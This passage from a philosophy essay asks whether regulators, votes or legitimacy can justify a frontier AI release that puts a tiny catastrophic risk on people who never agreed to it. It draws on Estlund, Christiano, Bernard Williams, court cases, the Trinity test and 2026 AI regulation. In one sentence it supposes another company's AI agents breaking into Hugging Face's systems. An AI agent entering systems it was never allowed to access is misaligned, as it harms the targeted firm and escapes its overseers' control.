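That argument goes further than Estlund does. Normative consent creates duties to obey, and Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, does not extend it to "coercion or other invasive actions". If a man wrongly refuses to lend his car to a friend who has often lent him hers, she still may not take it. Approving the example deployment allows the developer to impose a risk on the farmer and gives the farmer no order to obey.

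Another of Estlund's examples is more like imposing a small risk. If someone never lets her roommate play the stereo, her refusals eventually stop counting. A one-in-a-million risk might be like music from the next room, which people who live together have to tolerate to some extent. But the catastrophe would kill the farmer, whereas the stereo doesn't interfere with anyone's person or property. Estlund doubts that such interference is exactly the right test for whether a refusal counts, so his theory doesn't settle whether approval can permit the risk.

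Others reject normative consent even as a source of duties to obey. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority, and that if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedure gave the best answers rather than to a democratic one. For a technical matter like reactor safety, the best procedure might be a panel of engineers, and people could again ask what gives the engineers authority over them.

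### What approval can change

A regulator's approval might make a release lawful, make it morally permissible, or leave the farmer with no just complaint. An act can be lawful without being permissible, since legislatures sometimes legalise terrible things. A state can also enforce laws that do not morally bind the people subject to them, which Viehoff calls "authority gaps" in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*.

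Approval could also make a release permissible and still leave the farmer with a just complaint. Like the family whose home the fire crew flooded, an innocent woman convicted after a fair trial still has a just complaint, even if the jailer is right to keep her in prison.

If the farmer had an equal vote and lost, Christiano's argument could answer his objection that nobody gave him a say. He might still object that he faces the danger and gets nothing in return, and the vote alone doesn't answer that.

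### Approval in American and English courts

In practice, courts often treat official approval as permission to carry on an activity, and still let people sue over the harm it does.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost an arm after an injection of Wyeth's drug Phenergan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug in 1955 and later approved changes to its label, but a Vermont jury found the warnings inadequate and awarded Levine damages. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to reject Wyeth's argument that the FDA's approval should block her claim. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to add a stronger warning and, according to Noonan's (2009) summary of the ruling, made the manufacturer responsible for its label at all times.

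The legal issue was whether federal law displaced state law, so the ruling doesn't show that every approval leaves room for a lawsuit. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the majority, stressed that the Court had not considered what effect a specific regulation with the force of law would have. He also thought that such lawsuits sometimes help the FDA discover unknown hazards. An injured patient's claim can therefore improve later approvals.

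The Washington Legal Foundation had urged the Court to rule for Wyeth, arguing that verdicts like Levine's undermine the approval process and that too many warnings can harm health. This objection has some force, because a regulator has to consider patients whom a stronger warning might frighten away from a useful drug, while a jury sees only the patient who lost her arm. But even if the FDA struck the right balance, it doesn't follow that Levine should bear the whole loss.

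English law sometimes gives approval a stronger effect. PastPaperHero's notes on *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining Ltd* describe how Parliament authorised an oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales through the Gulf Oil Refining Act 1965, and nearby residents later sued over the noise, vibration and fumes. The House of Lords decided in 1981 that the company had a defence of statutory authority. According to E-Law Resources' summary of *Allen v Gulf Oil Refinery*, Lord Wilberforce said that the company had to show that nobody could build and run a refinery there without causing a nuisance, so the defence covered only unavoidable harm. A developer relying on a similar defence would have to show that it could not have reduced the residual risk, which is stricter than ALARP because the developer could not argue that reducing the risk further would cost too much.

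Permission from a local planning authority usually doesn't take away neighbours' right to sue. In *Hunter v Canary Wharf Ltd*, reported by isurv, London residents complained that a 250-metre tower had interfered with their television reception. They lost on other grounds, but Lord Hoffmann said it would be wrong for planning permission to take away third parties' private rights. In another case, reported by Estates Gazette, neighbours successfully sued over pig houses built in accordance with planning permission. Parliament can change this. *Planning for nuisance?* (2011) examines a 2008 Act that gives developers of major infrastructure projects the defence of statutory authority.

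In England, the legal effect of an approval depends heavily on who gives it. But even an Act of Parliament determines only whether the neighbours can win in court. Even if the residents of Milford Haven had no legal claim, they could still have been right to resent living beside the fumes so that other people could have fuel.

### Smallpox vaccination in Cambridge

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. State law made vaccination free and set a $5 fine for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that he and his son had reacted badly to earlier vaccinations, according to PastPaperHero's notes on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In that case, the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two. Curry TB Center's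 *Henning Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023) quotes the court's ruling that liberty could not exist for everyone if people could do as they pleased "regardless of the injury that may be done to others".

The board had accepted a small medical risk for a whole city. It had unusually good reasons, because smallpox was already spreading, anyone who refused vaccination might infect other people, and vaccination protected the residents who took the risk. The farmer doesn't endanger anyone by refusing the example deployment, and he may gain nothing by accepting it.

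Jacobson could also avoid the vaccine by paying the fine. The state punished him for disobeying but didn't force him to be vaccinated, which fits Estlund's distinction between giving someone an order and interfering with their body. The farmer couldn't pay a fine to avoid the risk from a model that somebody else releases.

The decision also leaves room for individuals to object to their own risk. According to Academy 4SC's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts (1905)*, it allows compulsory vaccination only against a real threat, and only if the vaccine doesn't harm the individual disproportionately. Jacobson had tried to offer evidence about vaccination, but the Supreme Court's opinion shows that the Massachusetts court treated some of it as mere personal opinion. If he was unusually vulnerable, he could fairly object that the board had judged his risk by the average resident's.

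### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, the United States tested the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico. Some physicists working on the bomb had wondered whether its heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Like the example deployment, the test seemed to carry a remote chance of killing everyone.

The best-known calculation is in an August 1946 report by the Los Alamos physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. Officials can't have relied on that report, since it was completed a year after the test, though scientists had examined the danger earlier. The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Even with pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they found that the losses exceeded the gains, so the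 reaction would die out. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce.

This calculation was about energy and did not give a probability of catastrophe. The physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

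Arthur Compton, a physicist and one of the project's leaders, later described the danger as a possible "ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In 1959, after interviewing him, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. The 1946 report contains no such figure. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, had dismissed the danger as soon as he heard of it. Compton may have come up with the number later to express how unlikely the scientists thought the disaster was.

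Taken at face value, the figure makes the test comparable to the example deployment. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If the physicists were right, the real danger was zero. But an official who believed Compton's figure and went ahead would still have gambled with other people's lives, as Beth did when she aimed a gun at Adam without knowing it held a blank.

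The officials who ran the test worked for an elected government, which gave them a better claim to act for the public than a private company. But voters knew nothing about the test, and most of the people supposedly at risk were not American. Christiano's condition of public equality requires that people be able to see that a decision treats them as equals, and secrecy made that impossible. Secrecy also kept outside scientists from checking the calculations, which weakened the officials' claim to the reliability that Estlund thinks authority needs.

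The officials had strong wartime reasons for secrecy, which might excuse them for not asking the public. But those reasons don't show that anyone had accepted the risk on the public's behalf. The comparison with Nazi rule was also much weaker by July, because Germany had surrendered in May.

The physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar objection in 1946, before the United States tested an atomic bomb underwater. He worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the reasons for thinking the tests safe were flimsy.

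### Can the people who gain speak for those who don't?

A developer might have the approval of both its users and a regulator. The users' approval is good evidence that the product is useful, but like the drunk pilot's passenger, they can waive only their own complaints. A legitimate regulator can add an independent check and a claim to act for everyone. If the regulator listens mainly to users, their support could even weaken that claim, because the farmer would have less reason to think the regulator gave his interests equal weight.

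A vote is different because the farmer takes part in it, but it can still impose a risk on people who gain nothing in return. Suppose 6 million of a country's 10 million people would each gain $100 from a release, the other 4 million would gain nothing, and everyone would face a risk worth $10 to avoid. If people vote for their own interests, the release passes easily.

Whether the 4 million have a complaint depends partly on later votes. Over ten similar decisions, someone who is in the majority six times gains $600 and bears $100 of risk, so she comes out $500 ahead. If the same 4 million people lose every time, each of them ends up $100 worse off despite having had an equal vote in every decision.

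Christiano calls such a group a persistent minority. He thinks its existence violates public equality, because its members have effectively no influence on the law, and that this undercuts the majority's authority. His remedies are partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Self-government could help a minority that didn't want a chemical works in its own region, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that starts elsewhere and kills everyone. A minority that objected to that kind of risk would have to rely more on consultation.

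Foreigners are in an even weaker position, since they have no vote. Christiano doesn't think national borders have ultimate moral significance, and he says Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States. For now, he expects them to get it through negotiations between governments, provided those governments represent their citizens and don't take unfair advantage of one another. A farmer has no say if his government takes no part in the negotiations or doesn't represent him.

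The result could also depend on who votes. If only 1 billion of the world's 8 billion people stood to gain from the example deployment, voters worldwide might well reject it, while voters in a country where most people were users might approve it.

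## Williams's view that a justified act can leave the wronged with a just complaint

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that a justified act can leave the people it wrongs with a just complaint. Suppose that a fair vote and a competent regulator have both approved the example deployment, and that its benefits make it the best choice on balance. On Williams's view, the farmer may still be right to say that the release wrongs him, though many people would reply that nobody can justly complain about a justified act. Williams gave his reasons in two essays, "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981) and *Politics and Moral Character* (1978).

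### Gauguin and the politician

The main example in "Moral Luck" is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. He cares about what he owes them and knows they will suffer, but he goes because he hopes to become a great artist. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams claims that only success could justify the choice, so any justification has to come afterwards. If the paintings turn out badly, Gauguin will have no basis for thinking he was right to go. If an injury on the journey stops him from painting again, he will have no justification either, but he will never find out whether he was wrong.

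Williams argues that even success may not help Gauguin justify himself to his family. It would give him something to say to them, but not the right to have them accept it.

Near the end of the essay, Williams argues similarly that when a politician does something ugly for a good result, the public may have reason to welcome the result, approve of the choice, and even want leaders who can make such choices. But it would be unreasonable to expect approval from the people the politician cheated, used or injured. Williams thinks it patronising to tell them that they have no complaint and are too close to events to see this. He thinks their complaints are justified, and that they may properly refuse a justification that everyone else may properly accept.

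Williams was arguing against what he later called the morality system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, one of that system's theses is that moral obligations cannot really conflict. On this thesis, if a politician ought to lie, he has no obligation to tell the truth, and the person he lies to has nothing to complain about. The expected-value view leads to the same result without mentioning obligations, because it treats the lie as one harm among others, outweighed by the benefits.

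### The drowning child and the moral remainder

Williams thinks that some justified acts leave no one with a complaint, even when someone loses out. Suppose a man breaks a routine promise to meet a friend because he has stopped to save a drowning child. He owes his friend an explanation, but once she has heard it, she would be unreasonable to go on complaining. He would be just as unreasonable to feel uneasy about what he did.

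Suppose a minister needs one more vote for a health bill that will save many lives. He gets it by promising a colleague that the hospital in her town will stay open, although he knows it will close. He had no other way to pass the bill, and he has no doubt that he acted for the best. His colleague can still truthfully say that he lied to her and used her. Williams writes that it would be "foolish" to tell people in her position that they have no right to complain, even if they come to understand why the politician did it. He calls what is left over in such cases the moral remainder.

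Williams thinks that these choices are a normal part of political life and that it is often clear what the politician should do. Someone who refused on principle ever to do anything of the kind probably couldn't pursue even the moral aims of politics. These choices differ from tragic ones, in which a person does wrong whatever he does.

Williams thinks a justified act is most likely to leave a remainder when it overrides a right for the sake of good consequences. Rights exist partly to stop people from setting them aside whenever that would produce a better result, so overriding one is a greater moral loss than giving up one good result for another. Williams accepts that rights can sometimes be overridden. He says that if every right had to be absolute, it would be plausible to conclude that there were no rights.

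This doesn't completely explain the difference between the two cases, because the friend also had a right that the man keep his promise, which he broke for the sake of a good result. Perhaps the difference is that she would have had a duty to release him from the promise if he had been able to ask, whereas the colleague had no duty to let the minister deceive her. If so, whether the example deployment leaves the farmer with a complaint depends on what it is for. He might have a duty to accept the risk if the model were the only way to stop a pandemic about to kill millions of people, but he would hardly have one if it mainly made office work faster.

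### The argument in steps

Williams never set out his argument as a list, but the two essays support this one:

1. An act can be justified on balance even though it overrides somebody's right.
2. When good consequences justify the act, the right often keeps some of its force, so that overriding it wrongs the person who holds it.
3. A person whom an act wrongs has a just ground for complaint.
4. The justification gives other people reason to approve of the act, but it does not oblige the person wronged to judge the act from their point of view.
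5. Therefore, a person can have a just complaint about a justified act, and may refuse a justification that others may accept.

The fourth premise doesn't allow people to ignore the facts. The minister's colleague may agree that the bill saved lives and that the minister had no other way to pass it. She may still refuse to treat those facts as settling the matter between them. A burglar cannot use the premise to reject the justification for his arrest, because the arrest did not wrong him.

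Most of the disagreement is over the second premise. Anyone who thinks the colleague's right lapsed when the lie became necessary will deny that the minister wronged her. Williams defends the premise mainly with examples, which will not persuade someone who feels no discomfort at the minister's lie. But that person has to be willing to tell the colleague that her complaint rests on a misunderstanding. Williams thinks the public ought to worry about the character of a politician who could sincerely say this to his victims.

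### The trustee and the outside chance

Both essays also discuss gambling with what belongs to other people. In "Moral Luck", Williams considers a trustee who looks after money for some children and chooses a high-risk strategy. The trustee would be free to take that risk with his own money but may not take it with theirs, even if all the profits would go to them. Williams adds that success does not even begin to remove the objection.

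Suppose the fund contains £100,000, and the trustee bets all of it on a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it. The expected value is £120,000, so he should take the gamble if only the expected amount of money matters. Even if he wins, the children can complain that he had no right to risk their money.

Williams also objects directly to the way politicians use expected value. In politics the possible benefits are very large, or can easily seem so, so even a small chance of them can appear to justify a great deal. People may find that a politician has violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

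Advocates of advanced AI often describe even larger benefits. Suppose the only benefit of the example deployment were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cure that would save 10 million lives. That is 10,000 expected lives saved, more than the release's 8,000 expected deaths, so the release would pass. But there would be a 99.9% chance that the cure never arrived and the developer had endangered everyone for no benefit.

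Williams's remark, however, is about cases where the victims' rights are definitely violated and only the good that is supposed to justify the violation is uncertain. In the example deployment, the harm is uncertain too, and unlikely. Applying his view to the farmer requires showing that merely exposing a person to a risk can wrong them in the way that cheating, using or injuring them does.

### From people who are hurt to people who are only exposed

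If the trustee's gamble succeeds, he has neither deceived the children nor made them poorer, but they still have a complaint. The minister's colleague might also lose nothing, if her hospital would have closed whatever she did, but the minister would still have lied to her. So the complaints that interest Williams depend on how one person has treated another, and do not always require damage.

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, has a similar example called Gauguin the Gambler. This Gauguin takes his family's life savings to Las Vegas, bets everything on zero at roulette, and wins. On an American wheel, which has 38 numbers, he had about a 97% chance of losing it all. He is glad he did it, but feels sick at having exposed his family to such a risk. Salow thinks winning does nothing to protect him from blame.

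If people can complain when someone gambles with their savings and wins, it seems they can also complain when someone gambles with their lives and nothing happens. The developer has risked the farmer's life without his permission, so the farmer would have a complaint about the exposure to risk itself, even if the release were justified on balance.

This argument is convincing for large risks but less convincing for a risk of one in a million, because the trustee and the gambler both took enormous chances. A trustee who buys safe government bonds also exposes the children to a very small chance of loss, and nobody thinks the children can complain about that.

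The other difference is that trustees and fathers have special duties to the people they expose, whereas the developer has never taken charge of the farmer's affairs. This matters less than it seems, because a stranger who gambled with the children's money would have even less right to do so than the trustee, who at least has the authority to invest it.

People can also complain about a tiny risk if someone takes it for his own ends. If the trustee lent the children's money to his own business on terms that gave them nothing extra, with a one-in-a-million chance that they would lose everything, they could fairly object because he took the risk for himself, not for them. The example deployment is like this loan if the farmer gets nothing from it, and more like the bonds if he shares in the benefits.

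But the trustee clearly overrides a right of the children, because they own the money he lends. Williams's argument applies to the farmer only if the farmer has a right against this particular risk, which is disputed. Someone who makes toast or drives past a stranger's house also puts another person's life at a tiny risk for his own ends, and most people don't think he overrides any right. The case for a right is stronger for the farmer than in the toast example, because the possible loss is total, the farmer may gain nothing, and he has no similar permission to endanger the developer. So it is plausible to extend the argument to the example deployment, but much less secure than applying it to the roulette player.

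### Why reluctance matters

Even if the farmer has a complaint, the release is still justified on balance. A critic could say the complaint makes no practical difference, since a developer would release the model whether it took the complaint seriously or ignored it.

Williams argues that people who feel no reluctance to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have little chance of refraining when those things are unnecessary. Nobody is simply disposed to get every decision right. Good judgement depends on habits of feeling, and in a group it also depends on which doubts people can raise and expect their colleagues to take seriously.

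Williams's second reason, which he expects fewer people to accept, is that reluctance is the correct response to a necessary wrong because the act involves a real moral loss. He is not asking leaders to look miserable while they do whatever they like, and he remarks that "sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians".

Suppose executives are discussing a release whose benefits appear slightly greater than its expected harm, and a safer version could be ready in six months. If they calculate that releasing now is still slightly better than waiting, an executive who relies on expected value alone has no reason to hesitate, but one who believes the release would wrong billions of people has a reason to look for a better plan and to be suspicious when the calculation supports what the company already wanted to do.

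Formal procedures can help people raise doubts. OpenAI's rules for training runs, for example, require a colleague to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent. But a colleague who found no flaws could still think that the company had no right to impose the remaining risk. The rules would give reluctance a clearer role if they also required someone to raise that objection.

Williams also points out that reaching the top of a political system tends to require ambition and professionalism, which don't always produce the best moral judgement. He suggests that a good system should offer successful careers below the very top to people who lack the ability to push their way there. The same could be true of a company where a safety researcher has to become an executive before anyone will listen to her.

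Williams's claim about reluctance is psychological, but he supports it with an argument about judgement, not with evidence about how reluctant people behave. A strict regulator might restrain an executive who felt no reluctance. A reluctant executive might also get used to imposing risks, especially after ten releases in a row had gone well. It therefore seems sensible to use reluctance to supplement outside checks, not to replace them.

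The complaint also affects what people owe one another after the decision. The minister owes his colleague an honest account of what he did, and probably an apology. He should also try to repair any harm the lie did her, if he can. A critic might accept that reluctance is useful, as an oversensitive smoke alarm can be, and still deny that the complaint is real. The usefulness of reluctance can't refute this on its own, but the minister's obligations count against it, because a useful but mistaken feeling would not create them.

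### Whether Gauguin's justification is a moral one

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in his own *Moral Luck*, objects that success doesn't morally justify Gauguin. If success would not let him justify himself to others, it may determine only how he feels about his own life, and those feelings need not be moral. Nagel argues that a moral judgement that success justified Gauguin would have to follow from a conditional judgement anyone could make beforehand, that leaving his family will be justified if he becomes a great painter and unforgivable if he doesn't.

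Nagel agrees that some moral verdicts depend on luck. A parent rushing upstairs after leaving a baby in a running bath knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it hasn't. But he objects that Gauguin's feelings about his success need not be such a verdict.

Williams replied that Nagel's objection has little force unless a moral justification must leave nobody with a just complaint, and that the political cases show that this requirement is too strong. In a later postscript, he questioned why it matters whether a reaction counts as moral. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, quotes him as saying that it is no comfort to a man whom everyone hates and despises to be told that their reactions are "not moral".

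Lang thinks this makes Gauguin's justification more puzzling. If his family may go on complaining, whether or not their complaints are moral ones, it is hard to see what he has gained. Lang tries six interpretations of the justification and finds problems with each. It might lie in the value of the paintings, for instance, but then it wouldn't matter whether Gauguin failed through lack of talent or through an accident on the way. It might lie in his no longer regretting his decision, but he may have no regrets only because he has stopped caring about his family.

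Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, separates regret from justification with the example of a girl who decides to have a child while far too young to look after it. Years later she loves the child and so can't wish she had decided differently, but the decision was still wrong. Wallace concludes that Gauguin's inability to regret leaving his family would not justify his decision either.

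These objections are strong against retrospective justification but much weaker against what Williams says about complaints. If Gauguin's success doesn't justify him, his family has the ordinary complaint of people harmed by an unjustified act. His case then doesn't support the numbered argument, which has to rely on the case of the politician. The politician doesn't need luck to justify his act, because he can state his reasons before he acts. A developer with a sound safety case and good evidence of benefits can do the same.

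### Whether the remainder is only regret

One could also object to Williams that the minister should regret what he did to his colleague, but that she has no complaint against him. People can regret harm they caused without having wronged anyone. Williams himself gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passenger in the same cab would not, and may want to make amends. He feels this even though he did nothing wrong, so perhaps the minister's unease is agent-regret too.

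In *Replies*, Wallace doubts that causing an accident is a very important basis for regret. He thinks people's attachments matter much more, so the child's parents have more reason for distress than the driver. If he is right, a defense of the moral remainder should not rest on how the person who acted feels.

The stronger reply is that the driver can tell the parents he could not have avoided hitting their child, whereas the minister can't say anything like that to his colleague, because he deliberately deceived her. Her complaint is about his choice, and it would be the same if he felt no regret. Queloz notes in *A Shelter from Luck* that Williams saw a use for ordinary guilt because it turns people's attention to the victims of their wrongdoing, which regret about the overall harm involved in passing the bill need not do.

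To test whether someone regards a loss merely as a cost that somebody has to cover, Williams asks whether their unease would disappear if they learned that an insurer had paid the victim. A driver who dents a parked car might feel fine once the owner has the money, but the minister could hardly feel that an insurance payment had settled things with his colleague.

Likewise, $10 from an insurer would not answer the farmer's objection that a company had gambled with his life without asking him. The developer also resembles the minister more than the lorry driver, because it knows about the residual risk when it chooses to release the model.

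The test shows that calling the remainder "regret" leaves out the part that concerns the minister's colleague. It doesn't prove that the minister wronged her, since people can feel guilty without having done anything wrong. But a critic who still denies that she has a complaint has to argue that her right lapsed, which means rejecting the second premise.

### People who enter a rough trade

Politicians know that other politicians will sometimes mislead them. The minister might tell his colleague that she should have expected to be misled and has no more right to complain than a boxer who gets punched. Williams calls this "Truman's kitchen-heat principle", after the American president's advice that people who can't stand the heat should get out of the kitchen. He thinks there is some truth in it, because people who understand politics should expect some roughness.

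The principle doesn't cover everyone, though. Some victims are outside politics, and some people inside it are treated worse than they could reasonably have expected. The people who relied on the closed hospital never agreed to the minister's rules. Williams also thinks some political acts are too bad for anyone's expectations to excuse.

In the AI industry, the principle might apply to investors who lose money and to companies that lose customers to a rival. It works less well for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and should expect tough competition, but not that another company's agents will break into its systems. The farmer never entered the industry. A developer could claim that everyone enters it by living in a modern economy, but the farmer cannot leave that economy, and the claim would amount to an appeal to tacit consent.

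People sometimes defend harsh acts by pointing to a professional role. A lawyer may have to harass a witness because his client is entitled to a full defence. Williams notes that the client at least has no reason to regret this, and that a lawyer usually hides things from the other side, not from the client. When politicians hide something, however, they hide it from the voters they are supposed to serve. A developer that keeps part of its safety case secret may have good security reasons, but it is hiding the information from the people it puts at risk. That makes it harder to claim that it acts on their behalf.

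### The example deployment before and after the outcome

Suppose the farmer has a right against the developer's gamble, and the release is justified anyway. On Williams's view, the developer may go ahead, but it can't honestly claim that nobody has a just objection. Before the release, it can show the farmer the safety case, describe the benefits and explain why no safer plan would provide them. He can believe all of this and still object that the company has no right to risk his life. The same explanation may reasonably satisfy a user who expects to benefit.

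In all likelihood, nothing terrible then happens. The developer might say that events have proved it right, since everyone is still alive. The trustee could say something similar after a successful gamble, and it would not answer the children. Survival is also very weak evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk had been 1 in 1,000, everyone would still have survived with a probability of 99.9%. Compared with that possibility, survival makes the developer's estimate more likely by a factor of only

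$$\frac{0.999999}{0.999}\approx 1.001.$$

Salow distinguishes two ways of judging a past decision. One uses everything people have learned since. The other uses only the information available at the time, but lets the decider apply values she has since gained reason to hold. He illustrates the second with a couple who adopt a boy because he has a cute smile, although another boy needs a home much more. Once they have raised the boy they adopted, his welfare rightly has special importance for them, and they can approve of their choice without any new information.

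Salow thinks only this second kind of approval makes blame inappropriate. A developer that points to a lucky result relies on the first kind. The second would require it to have acquired a new value with a genuine claim on it, and Salow thinks such changes come mainly from personal relationships and projects. A company's pride in a successful product does not seem comparable to love for a son.

The farmer's attitude could also change. If the model led to a drug that saved his daughter, he might be unable to wish that the company had never released it. By Wallace's reasoning, his gladness would not show that the release was justified. He could still decide to drop his complaint, though a neighbour who gained nothing could keep hers.

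If the model killed 10 million people, the bereaved families could complain about actual deaths, the kind of injury Williams had in mind, and would not need to argue that mere exposure to risk had wronged them. Evidence that the release had been a reasonable gamble might persuade a court or a historian that the developer had acted for the best, but the families would not have to accept this as an answer to their complaint.

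If the model killed everyone, there would be nobody left to complain, apologise or pass judgement. Nagel thinks some acts are so terrible or dangerous that even a good result could not excuse them, though he doesn't say how much risk is too much. People would have to decide beforehand whether the example deployment was such an act. The farmer would also have to complain beforehand to have any chance of preventing the catastrophe, and his complaint would be most useful while the people in charge were still reluctant enough about the deployment to listen.

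## Whether public authority carries over to frontier AI deployments

On Williams's account, a politician who does something ugly for a good result can defend it by appealing to what we want done, what system of government we want, and what sort of people we want working in it. The minister who lied to pass his health bill can say that voters wanted the bill, and that no parliament could pass such bills without some hard bargaining. His colleague may reject this defense, but she is part of the "we" it appeals to, since she votes in the same elections and lives under the same laws.

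A developer that releases a model with a residual risk does not obviously act on behalf of everyone it puts at risk. Its investors and users may want the release, but the farmer has never been part of an arrangement that lets the company decide for him. The developer could use the politician's defence only if it had political authority, most obviously from a government that approved the release.

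### The basic legitimation demand

*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) examines what makes a state's power legitimate. Williams starts from what he calls the first political question, how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state that answers it by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams concludes that a state must justify its power to every person over whom it claims authority, and that having the power does not by itself justify using it. He calls this the basic legitimation demand.

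Williams's example of a failure is ancient Sparta's treatment of the Helots, a people the Spartans held in slavery. The Spartans openly regarded the Helots as enemies, and in at least one period, Spartan officials taking office renewed a declaration of war on them. Williams therefore thinks a Helot revolt was just an attempt to fight back. A state that claims a group as its subjects but gives them virtually no protection also can't give them a reason not to revolt.

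Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. If a landlord's priests have taught the peasants since childhood that landlords deserve to rule, the peasants' agreement is no evidence that the landlord's power is legitimate.

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to a company, which gives the farmer no orders. But Williams says a demand for justification is always genuine when one party coerces another and claims the other would be wrong to fight back. Suppose the farmer lived near the developer's data centre and tried to cut off its power the night before the example deployment. The police would arrest him, and the developer would say he had acted wrongly. The state would expose him to the risk by allowing the release, and would also forbid him to resist it, so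 it would owe him a justification for both.

This stretches Williams's idea, because a one-in-a-million risk is far less severe than the treatment of the Helots. It also helps only if the farmer lives under the state that protects the developer, because Williams says that a state owes this justification to its subjects, and he finds no general right to become a subject.

### A company that the people exposed cannot remove

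Voters who dislike how a minister handles risk can vote against his party, but the farmer can't vote out the developer's chief executive. If the farmer has never been a customer, he can't take his business elsewhere either.

A private company seems able to impose a risk with public authority, provided that somebody answerable to the public has looked at the risk and could have refused it. For example, licensed firms run nuclear plants even though the public doesn't elect their directors. An elected government makes the rules, an inspector can shut the plant, and voters can replace the government.

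As of early December 2026, developers do not need approval from any American or European regulator before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer to requiring approval, since companies there must file public-facing generative AI services with the authorities after a security assessment, though this process largely concerns the content the services produce.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory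 licence. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce against the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in this scheme if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, officials may already be able to delay a release in practice. But as with the Trinity test, secrecy prevents the decision from meeting Christiano's condition of public equality.

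The government has also interrupted a release by other means. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and that the company responded by disabling the models for all users. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

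That episode is evidence that governments have some power over AI companies, but it is less useful to the farmer. The order restricted who could use the models, on grounds of American national security, and gave foreigners no say in whether the models should exist. Williams demands reasons, and even the company said it had not received them in any detail.

Three American states have passed laws that apply to large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the laws' requirements, and Tam's *United States* gives the date of the Illinois audits.

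| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent compliance audits from 2028 |

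Under all three laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission. The Illinois audits are the closest to an outside check, but they establish only whether a company has followed the rules, and a company could follow them all while imposing a risk the public would reject. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI was recently spending more than $500,000 a day just on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, so the maximum first penalty would equal about two days of that spending.

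The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Companies don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can make them restrict or withdraw one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) criticises the Act for not directly confronting the risk of human extinction. The accompanying code of practice does include loss of control among the risks that participating companies must assess.

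On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none has become law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs.

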